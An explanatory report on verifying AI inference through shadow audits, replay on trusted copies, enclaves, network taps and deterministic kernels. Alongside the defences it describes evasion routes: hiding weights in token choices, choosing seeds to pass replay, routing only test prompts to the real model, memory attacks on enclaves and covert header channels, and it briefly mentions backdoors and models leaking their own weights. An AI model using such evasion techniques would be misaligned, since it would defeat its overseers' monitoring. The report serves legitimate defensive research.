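# Checking a model's outputs with an audited copy in isolated hardware

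## What is a shadow audit, and what influence is it meant to catch?

A shadow audit checks an AI model while people are using it. The provider runs the live system, which is the model as users get it, with all the software and hardware around it. A trusted copy of the model, or a separate monitor, runs on hardware that the provider cannot alter, and the verifier looks for outputs that the declared model, input and settings do not explain. The verifier may be a customer who buys answers from a hosting company, or it may belong to the same firm as the provider, as when an AI developer wants to know whether an intruder controls one of its servers.

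Developers and outside testers examine a model before release. After release, its outputs reach users through many systems that those tests may not have covered. Someone may have changed those systems, or they may have broken.

### A fault that testing missed

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. On 25 or 26 August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, deployed new code for choosing tokens on its TPUs, chips that Google designs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives both dates. The code exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and the shortcut sometimes left out the most likely one altogether. The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic withdrew the code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after user complaints about Opus that fitted the same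 bug.

Anthropic's engineers had seen a related fault in December 2024, when the TPU code occasionally dropped the top token because two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. They patched around it. The August rewrite was meant to fix the cause, so they removed the patch, which had been hiding the deeper fault. That fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The test case that Anthropic sent to the compiler's developers returned correct results on ordinary CPUs. This was a small-scale shadow audit, since it compared the results of the same calculation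 on different hardware.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as a reason to verify model outputs. It attributes the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in English answers to the same bug, but Anthropic traces them to a separate misconfiguration deployed the same week.

### How a model picks its next word

Suppose a model has received the words "The kettle is on the". What it learned in training sits in its weights, typically billions of numbers. From the weights and the text so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Say that the three highest logits are 3 for "stove", 2 for "counter" and 1 for "shelf", and ignore the rest. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities:

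p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the temperature T controls how evenly probability is spread across the tokens. At a temperature of 1, "stove" has a probability of 67%, "counter" 24% and "shelf" 9%. At 0.5, "stove" rises to 87%, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

The software then picks a token using random-looking numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence. One common method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "stove" covers 0 to 0.665, "counter" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "shelf" covers the rest. If the number drawn is 0.80, the software picks "counter". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and another that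 adds seeded noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. With either method, the same probabilities and seed always produce the same token, so a verifier who has the weights, prompt, settings and seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

In this example, Anthropic's bug would remove "stove" before the draw, leaving "counter" with 73% of the line and "shelf" with 27%. A draw of 0.30 would then give "counter" and a draw of 0.80 would give "shelf". Both make good English, so a reader would suspect nothing. A verifier who repeated the draw would find the wrong token about 84 times in 100, since the faulty and healthy servers would produce the same word in the other 16.

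The serving stack is everything between the stored weights and the delivered text: the code, the chips, any prompt text that the provider adds, and the sampling step. The toy example leaves out rounding errors, which vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the arithmetic, so even two honest runs can occasionally produce different outputs. These harmless differences make verification a research problem.

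### Same weights, different vendors

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many hosting companies sell access to the model. Moonshot compared how these vendors' versions made tool calls, which are requests by the model to run an outside program such as a search. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference.

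That range looks worse than it is, because even the official service scores below 100% when its own runs are compared. In a later round, dated 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results on 4,000 requests. Its F1 score combines the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made. For the K2-0905 version, repeated runs of the official service averaged 84%, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The hosting company Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%; Nebius's version made 644 tool calls where the official one made 1,274. The earlier round may have had a somewhat different baseline, but a vendor in the low seventies was probably only ten or fifteen points below an honest rerun.

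The causes engineers have found are mostly mundane. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the anomalies the company investigated to misused decoding parameters, such as temperature. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind the widely used open-source serving engine vLLM, advises users to take versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the fixed layout that turns a conversation into a single stream of tokens. The problem is not limited to Kimi. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) relays a benchmark in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored differently on a mathematics exam depending on the host.

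Some gaps look more deliberate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied shadow APIs, its term for unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprinting method, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions, and 45.83% failed. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper cautions that a fingerprint match is probabilistic evidence and does not establish what the operator intended.

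A dishonest provider could also prepare for inspection. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that recognises published test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, while a cheaper model answers everything else. Scheduled benchmarks would not catch this, which is a good reason to check a random sample of ordinary traffic. Most proposals for replay assume this kind of sampling. Replay means running a logged input and output through the trusted copy to see whether the copy would have produced that output.

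### What researchers call it

The most common name for this work is inference verification, where inference means running a trained model. Rinberg and colleagues define it as confirming that a text came from a specific model running correct inference and not from a tampered or substituted process. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the terms "re-computation" and "retroactive verification", and calls the provider the "prover", a word from cryptography. He considers an agreement between rival nations to restrain AI development, in which each side complies only if cheating is likely to be detected. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses "inference authenticity" for the goal and "software replay verification" for one way to approximate it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses "auditable inference" for a scheme in which the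 client recomputes selected blocks of the model's layers.

"Audit" usually means something broader than a shadow audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for third-party examination of a developer's safety and security claims, including staff interviews, governance records and security practices. A shadow audit would supply one technical part of that, closest to what they call continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing surfaces such as API behaviour and configuration drift. They judge that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The higher of these would be strong enough to rule out material deception by the company.

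"Shadow" has other uses. In privacy research, a shadow model is one that an attacker trains to imitate a target model. The attacker uses it to learn how such models respond to data they have seen in training, and then to infer whether a particular record was in the target's training data. In software engineering, a shadow deployment sends a copy of live traffic to a new version of a program so that engineers can compare it with the old version before release. Users never receive the new version's answers. This setup resembles a shadow audit, except that the engineers trust the live version and use it to check the shadow.

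### Where influence can sit

Influence on a model's outputs can enter through the serving stack, the weights or the inputs, and the entry point matters more for detection than the motive.

Influence can come from the serving stack, when the provider's machinery does something that the declared weights and settings would not have done. Examples include Anthropic's bug, a wrong temperature, and a cheaper model sold under a better one's name. Deliberate versions can be much subtler. Cankaya lists unreported changes to the inference software, hidden computation run alongside the declared work, and steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues focus on an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights through its answers. In the kettle example, such an attacker could send "stove" for a 0 and "counter" for a 1, and the recipient could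 reconstruct the weights from enough answers.

Influence in the weights is trained-in behaviour, so it can operate while the server runs exactly as declared, and every exact copy of the model has the same disposition. It may be a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which advances some actor's interests without disclosure. Rinberg and colleagues concede in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence where a model gives away its own weights as intended behaviour.

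Inputs reach the model through the serving stack, but they need separate treatment. In a case from April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had complained of worse answers for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found that its API and inference layer were unaffected. One cause was a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's words) with an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop due to this line. Another cause was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation at every turn instead of once after an idle hour. If a verifier had replayed those requests exactly as the server received them, the copy would have produced the same worse answers and the check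 would have passed. To catch an altered input, the verifier needs an independent record of what the input should have been.

### Three kinds of checker

An exact copy, or shadow copy, has the weights and settings that the live system is declared to have. It allows the most precise comparison, token by token, but methods that replay with the same seed need the weights, the readable prompt and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the customer of a closed model never has all three. The owner of the weights does, which is why *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) has the owner replay prompts on a trusted server.

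A reference model is deliberately different from the declared model. It might be an earlier version or a model from another developer. The verifier therefore can't expect token-by-token agreement and has to decide which disagreements are suspicious. A monitor reads the outputs, and perhaps the inputs, and judges whether something is wrong with them, without comparing them to another model's outputs.

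| Where the influence sits | Exact copy | Different reference model | Monitor of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving stack | Yes, if the effect exceeds benign noise | Only if the effect exceeds the models' ordinary differences | Only if the text itself looks wrong |
| Weights | No, if the copy shares them | Possibly, if the reference lacks the behaviour and the trigger comes up | Possibly, if the behaviour is recognisable in the output |
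| Inputs | Only with an independent record of the proper input | Only with such a record | Possibly, if the monitor receives the full input or the effect is plain |

These entries describe what each checker could do in principle. The exact copy is clearly better at detecting a tampered server, but it has no advantage in detecting problems in its own weights. The other two checkers are less precise but might detect what the copy cannot. Each entry assumes that the provider cannot access the checker. An operator who could alter the live server and the copy in the same way would leave no difference to find, and an operator who controlled a monitor could make it report anything. These risks explain the interest in separate verification servers and in trusted execution environments, which are regions of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

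## How is the checking copy kept apart from the system it checks?

An AI developer that fears an intruder on its inference servers can put the checking copy on another server in the same company. Rinberg and colleagues describe this arrangement in detail. They assume the attacker fully controls the machine that answers users, and try to place the checker where the attacker cannot reach it. Designs for cases where the verifier distrusts the whole company, or where two governments distrust each other's chips, need more elaborate hardware.

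### A verification server inside the company

A gateway passes users' requests to the inference server and returns the answers. It logs every input and output, along with the seed, model release and code version. A separate verification server picks entries from the log at random and replays them through a trusted copy of the model and code. If the results differ from the logged answers by more than a set threshold, the security team investigates.

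The verification server already has the finished answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in one pass, called prefill, and get the scores for every position at once. Generating the answer again would be less efficient because the chip would have to reload a large amount of data from memory for each token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generating short texts uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prefill does.

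Prefill also stops one mismatch from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If the copy wrote its own answer and chose "counter" where the live system had chosen "stove", the two texts would diverge from that word on. With prefill, the copy predicts each token from the logged text that precedes it.

Nobody is waiting for the checker's results, so it can be slow. Its code can stay simple and change rarely, which makes tampering easier to notice. The inference server's code is much harder to keep simple because it has to serve many users quickly.

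The company can choose how strictly to separate the two. The least strict option is to use access controls and containers, which separate programs that share a machine. The strictest is an air gap, where the verification server has no network connection, except perhaps at limited times over a secure channel. The company could also run the checker inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or have independent teams run several verification servers. If all of this is too expensive, it could check against a version of the code that it saved before the attacker got in. It would need to know when the attacker got in, and legitimate changes made since the saved version might also show up as discrepancies.

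Rinberg and colleagues have fairly capable attackers in mind. They want to help companies move from level 3 to level 4 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A company at level 3 can stop crime syndicates and insiders, while one at level 4 can stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions. Such an institution could probably break out of a container.

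### What the company still has to trust

With this design, the company no longer has to trust the inference server, but it still has to trust the gateway, the log, the verification server, the source of the seeds and the process that picks the sample.

The log is probably the weakest of these. An attacker who controlled it could leave an answer out, or log the answer the model would have given and send the user something else. The replay would pass in both cases, however well the company had isolated the checker. The gateway must also block any output that has no matching input, or the attacker could send extra messages that nobody could replay.

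Cryptography can protect the entries once the gateway has written them. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping ledgers of the hashes of every logged answer and every model version, signed with a key that only the logging device holds. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, works out a similar record for models that keep learning while in use:

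h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_{t−1} ‖ Hash(B_t))

Here W_t is the weights after update t, B_t is the data that went into the update, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and a verifier needs only the latest hash to detect the change. Without any saved hash, the verifier can't detect it, because the company could recompute the entire chain. An unbroken chain shows only that nobody has edited the record since the company wrote it. Nagaraj devotes half the paper to owners who have a reason to leave updates out, since reporting a large change could mean halting the model for review.

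The attacker must also be unable to predict or influence which answers the company will check. Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to a panopticon, a prison where inmates behave because they cannot tell when the guard is watching. They add that the comparison fails if the attacker can take everything at once, before any check has happened.

The verification server adds a risk of theft because it holds another copy of the weights. The company can limit this risk by blocking nearly all traffic out of the server. This is possible because the server only has to report a verdict, whereas an inference server has to send text to users continuously.

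The company also has to assume that nothing leaks by other routes, such as message timing or the machine's power use. The proposal does not cover someone stealing a disk.

The paper contradicts itself about who may choose the seeds. Its main threat model allows outside attackers to choose them, while an appendix requires that no attacker can choose or influence them. The appendix's rule is safer because without it, an attacker in the kettle example who wanted to send "counter" could try seeds until the draw produced that word. The log would contain the true seed, the copy's output would match the answer, and the message would get through. To follow the appendix, a company would have to generate the seeds itself on a trusted machine, limit how often the server could retry an answer, and prevent customers from setting their own seeds.

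When the check raises an alarm, Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing the affected accounts, isolating the machines that keep producing suspicious answers, and interviewing users who may have an innocent explanation. The log contains everyone's conversations, so they also propose counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely only when a count gets too high.

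The paper's experiments tested the scoring of answers on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, but did not test the isolation. The acknowledgements thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but give no details.

Even a complete version would mainly help the company. A customer who suspects the company of swapping models would gain little from it, because the company runs the gateway, the log and the copy, and the customer needs evidence that the company cannot fake.

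### How a TEE shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment is meant to supply that evidence. The processor sets aside a protected region, often called an enclave, and keeps other software out of it. This includes the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that divides one machine among several customers. Many designs also encrypt what the enclave stores in memory. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, including AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves enough room for a small language model.

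Isolation alone does not help remote customers, because they cannot see whether the enclave exists or what it contains. The hardware therefore computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware and software loaded when the enclave starts. Changing a single character of the software would change the measurements.

The chip then signs the measurements with a secret key that is supposed to never leave the chip, and this signed statement is the attestation. The customer checks the signature against the chip vendor's public key, which shows that the statement came from a genuine chip. The customer also compares the measurements with those of software that someone has inspected. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and work out what the measurements should be.

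Attestation also lets people send secrets into the enclave. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in the signed statement. A model's owner can then encrypt the weights so that only that enclave can decrypt them, even though it runs on somebody else's machine.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to let people check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed a safety test. In this scheme, the provider wants to keep the weights secret, the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, and neither trusts the company that hosts the machine.

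The scheme has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The provider loads the model into an enclave, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The enclave then issues an attestation that links the hash of the smaller model to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that faulty or malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the signing. It publishes the score, with an attestation, in a public log.
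3. **Use.** An enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the public log, and stops if they differ. It returns each answer with an attestation that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. Users should be able to verify which model ran (model verifiability), which test was applied to it (audit verifiability) and that a given answer came from it (output verifiability). The weights and test data should stay secret (confidentiality), the hashes and build steps should be public (transparency), and nothing from one user's session should remain for the next (statelessness).

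The attestation covers both the prompt and the answer, so a user could find out whether someone had altered the prompt on its way to the model. An ordinary replay from the provider's log would not reveal this. The attestation covers the answer as it leaves the enclave, so users would notice later changes to the text only if they checked the signature.

The preparation stage shows that the smaller model came from the original, but the two can still behave differently. In the prototype, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in four bits scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while the sixteen-bit version, running on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU), scored 58.9%. If a provider had the small model audited but served the large one, it would be asking users to accept the audit result as an approximation.

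The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, which forced it to use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues gave each set-up 500 prompts per benchmark and measured these costs:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mostly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this second ratio as 21.7, but by the paper's own prices, 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support confidential computing, though they did not test this. When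 they wrote, an enclave could not span several such GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

A company could also run only the checking copy in an enclave. At the prototype's prices, a checker that regenerated one answer in fifty would cost about as much as the entire live service on GPUs. Using prefill or a GPU enclave would lower that cost.

Everyone in this scheme has to trust the chip's vendor. In the prototype, the vendor is Amazon, which also owns the machines. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party rely on the attestation it trusts most. But it would also give attackers more chances to steal the weights and the test, since they would only need to break one enclave.

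### Attacks through the memory

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on widely used Intel and AMD chips, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small, cheap device between the processor and its memory modules. For these chips, the attacks undermine a claim Schnabl and colleagues made earlier that year, that encrypting all memory can thwart even physical attacks.

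The attacks exploit the way these processors save time when encrypting memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, and they don't fully check that what they read back is the latest version. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can capture encrypted data and replay it later. WireTap and TEE.fail used repeated patterns in the encrypted data to recover the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for an enclave that does not exist. TEE.fail also showed that this could undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which depends partly on the processor beside them.

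Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks of this kind, which need physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for customers who rent machines from a large cloud company and mainly fear hackers. It is a more serious problem when a shadow audit checks the machine's owner, who has physical access and may have a motive to cheat. The same enclave could still be useful in the scenario Rinberg and colleagues study, where the attacker has broken into a company's servers over the network.

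None of the three attacks targeted Nitro. A verifier can also refuse attestations from software with a known flaw, because the measurements identify its version. That doesn't help against a weakness in the memory encryption, which a software update is unlikely to fix. For now, a verifier who relies on a TEE also needs some assurance about who can open the machine.

### Taps on the cables

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have an even harder problem. The provider would be a state and its companies, and the verifier would be a rival state. The verifier would want to know that a data centre ran only the work the provider declared, but the provider would not want to reveal its weights, code or customers' conversations.

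Neither side could trust a chip made by the other, or perhaps any chip it had not made itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya cites research in which the saboteur altered only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change left the chip's layout intact and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

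Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore monitor the cables instead of the chips. They build on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes network taps as one of six layers of verification. A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. If every cable into the data centre has a tap, and guards and sensors make sure there is no other way in or out, the taps copy all the data that enters or leaves.

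The taps send the verifier only hashes of this traffic. The provider keeps the full text, which may include customers' prompts and the model's answers. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The provider cannot substitute more innocent-looking data, because it would give a different hash.

Hashes of very short messages would reveal their contents. A service that streams its answers may send one token per message. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the verifier could hash every possible message in advance and match each hash it receives to a token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the chip could guess a sequence of about seven tokens in that time, since 1,000⁷ is 10²¹. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing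 each hash over many messages.

The taps also have to deal with messages hidden outside the text. Every internet packet has a header with fields the sender can fill in freely, such as a port number. A client that chose between ports 5000 and 5001 would send one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The proposed gateway replaces these values with random ones and translates them back when the reply arrives. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so nobody can send a message through their timing.

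Both sides must contribute to the random values, because a side that chose them alone could hide messages in them. Each side's device first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

Many of these checks depend on a simple piece of glass. A fibre splitter divides the light in a cable into two copies, and it contains no electronics in which someone could hide a fault. With splitters in the right places, each side can watch the other's devices without being able to interfere with them:

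| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Device that hashes the traffic | Verifier | The provider computes the same hashes from its own records |
| Device that forwards the hashes on a fixed schedule | Provider | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |
| Source of random header values | Each side relies on its own device | Both sides watch the gateway's output |
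| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both sides inspect them, if necessary in a laboratory |
| Guards, sensors and walls | Both | Both sides test the sensors, and inspectors of mixed backgrounds watch each other |

The last row is especially important because a hidden radio transmitter or a signal on the power line would bypass the taps. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to physical security. Their taps also sit at the edge of the data centre, so they can't monitor what happens inside. A provider could run a secret calculation and smuggle out a very short result, even if it could not smuggle out a model. The largest remaining leak is through the wording of the model's answers, and only a precise replay can reduce it.

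### The guarded replay room

Cankaya's draft places that replay in an air-gapped room inside the provider's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

The verifier uses a one-way optical link to send in the hashes it wants to check. The provider supplies the corresponding data and the details needed to repeat the calculation. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, replays the calculation, and tests whether the work complied with the agreement. The clusters then compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If they find no problem, the outgoing message may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

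Replaying a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore splits the job between a small, simple computer that its owner trusts and a fast one that nobody has to trust. The simple computer sends the fast one the inputs but withholds the output that the provider claimed, then compares that output with the fast computer's result. A compromised fast chip cannot fake a match without the claimed output, so it has to do the calculation properly.

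If the provider cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If the replay gives a different result, the provider may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with each other, one of them may be faulty or compromised. Cankaya thinks the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss every discrepancy as a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse over an honest error.

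Disagreements also leak information, because the verifier's cluster could give a wrong verdict on purpose, and the missing message would convey one bit about the provider's secrets. Cankaya would limit how often such faults may occur. He is much stricter about leaks from this room than from the rest of the data centre, because in this room the verifier's own programmable machines handle the provider's weights and customer data. The room might need only three server racks, which makes very strict guarding more practical.

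Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the room unnecessary. These cryptographic proofs would let the provider show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya treats them as a fallback for now because they are slow. In one experiment he cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so reproducing AI chips' exact rounding errors in them remains an unsolved problem.

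### What exists so far, and what it might cost

Engineers have built many of the parts for other purposes. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial tapping devices to record and timestamp its traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Arms-control researchers have built systems that analyse secret measurements of nuclear warheads and show inspectors only a yes or no. Another group has prototyped a small, simple chip that checks a larger processor's work before letting any output through.

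Nobody has reported combining these parts into a working system for AI. Cankaya and colleagues specified their gateway and simulated it in software, where it ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that dedicated hardware would close this gap, since other systems already process traffic at such speeds. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the header-cleaning device to be built in fixed circuits, which he notes nobody has yet done. The replay room exists only as a design, although he has written a proof-of-concept program that reproduces an AI chip's arithmetic for a small model.

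Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. The provider's storage would cost more. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million. This estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes that every GPU runs at full speed all year and that each token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper, with no compression. Even so, they put it below 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

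These estimates leave out the guards, the shielding and the replay room. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a complete system only if it cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%. He has not yet estimated whether the full design would meet that target.

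## Why do two honest copies disagree, and can they be made to match exactly?

A strict replay check needs an honest copy to reproduce the live system's result exactly. Rounding errors often prevent this, because they depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

AI chips do much of their arithmetic in formats with few digits. One of these, FP16, stores each number in 16 bits. Between 32,768 and its maximum of 65,504, it can represent only multiples of 32. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the consequence with three FP16 numbers, a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

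(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the result rounds to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A language model may add thousands of products to get a single internal value, so it could add them in many different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with just eight numbers. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

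### What changes the order

Thinking Machines argues that unpredictable timing among a GPU's many cores is mostly not why copies disagree, though it is a common explanation. Timing can affect the result when a program uses an atomic add, an operation that adds the cores' results in whatever order they arrive, but running a language model rarely requires one. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives the same answer to the last bit.

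The usual cause of disagreement is the batch size. Each operation on a GPU runs as a small program called a kernel. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the software may switch to a kernel that splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

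Cankaya tested this by keeping one request fixed and varying the others in its batch. Adding requests generally changed the fixed request's numbers, although some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, could give identical results. Batch size had no effect when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the results.

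Software updates can also change which kernel runs. On Nvidia's A100 chip, updating the company's CUDA toolkit from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's internal values by 1–5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

Two A100 cards give identical results, and so do an H100 and an H200, which share a design, but an A100 and an H100 give different results. Badash and colleagues found one reason in the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply small blocks of numbers. To add 16 products, the A100 adds the first eight and then the other eight, while the H100 adds all 16 in one step and keeps an extra bit of precision. They also report a short sum that comes to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, which is puzzling because they found that the two chips' tensor cores have the same structure.

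Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The rest of the batch affects how many tokens reach each expert, which can change the size of the expert's calculation and possibly the kernel used. A tiny rounding difference could also make the router choose a different expert, which would change the result far more than the rounding itself. However, routing does not add randomness of its own. When Cankaya repeated runs of several such models, including GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, under fixed conditions, the results matched exactly.

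The one exception in his tests was Kimi-K2-Thinking, and he traced the problem to a kernel that unpacks compressed weights using atomic adds. Qwen3-8B had the same problem, and switching to a different kernel solved it.

### How one token changes the rest

Rounding differences usually leave the text unchanged. In the kettle example, "stove" scored 3 and "counter" scored 2, so an error in the seventh digit would almost never change which word is chosen. If the two scores were nearly tied, the same error could reverse their order, and the two texts would diverge from that word on.

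Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly the outputs diverge. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again at six requests per second so that the batch size varied, with each answer 512 tokens long. In the 80 answers they plotted, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and a few agreed to the end. After the first mismatch, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

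In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The standard version of the vLLM serving engine produced 80 different answers, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the same test, says the model was Qwen3-235B-A22B and the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens.

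A verifier who compared whole texts would therefore accuse many honest providers. Prefill stops one mismatch from spreading, but small numerical differences remain at each position.

### Changing the live service

Thinking Machines solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only the three model operations that involve long sums need new kernels: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) and a normalisation step that keeps values in a steady range. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

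The new kernels are slower because they no longer split sums among idle cores. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second. The mode also slows every request in the batch, even if only one needs a reproducible answer. In one test with 11 requests, turning it on for a single request cut the total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

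LLM-42 instead lets the server generate tokens with its ordinary fast kernels and then check them. After a fixed number of tokens, the server runs them through the model again in a block of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. Suppose the fast pass wrote "stove and starting to boil", but the second pass chooses "about" instead of "starting". The server keeps "stove and", replaces "starting" with "about", discards "to boil" and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate values stored during the fast pass, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. Users see only tokens that have passed this check.

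More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, and even when every request had to be reproducible, it beat SGLang's batch-invariant mode on seven of eight workloads that were not time-sensitive. In the prototype, however, each check briefly pauses every request on the server. The provider also runs the check, so LLM-42 does not protect against a dishonest provider. It is still useful for a shadow audit because a verifier's server with the same set-up should produce the same text.

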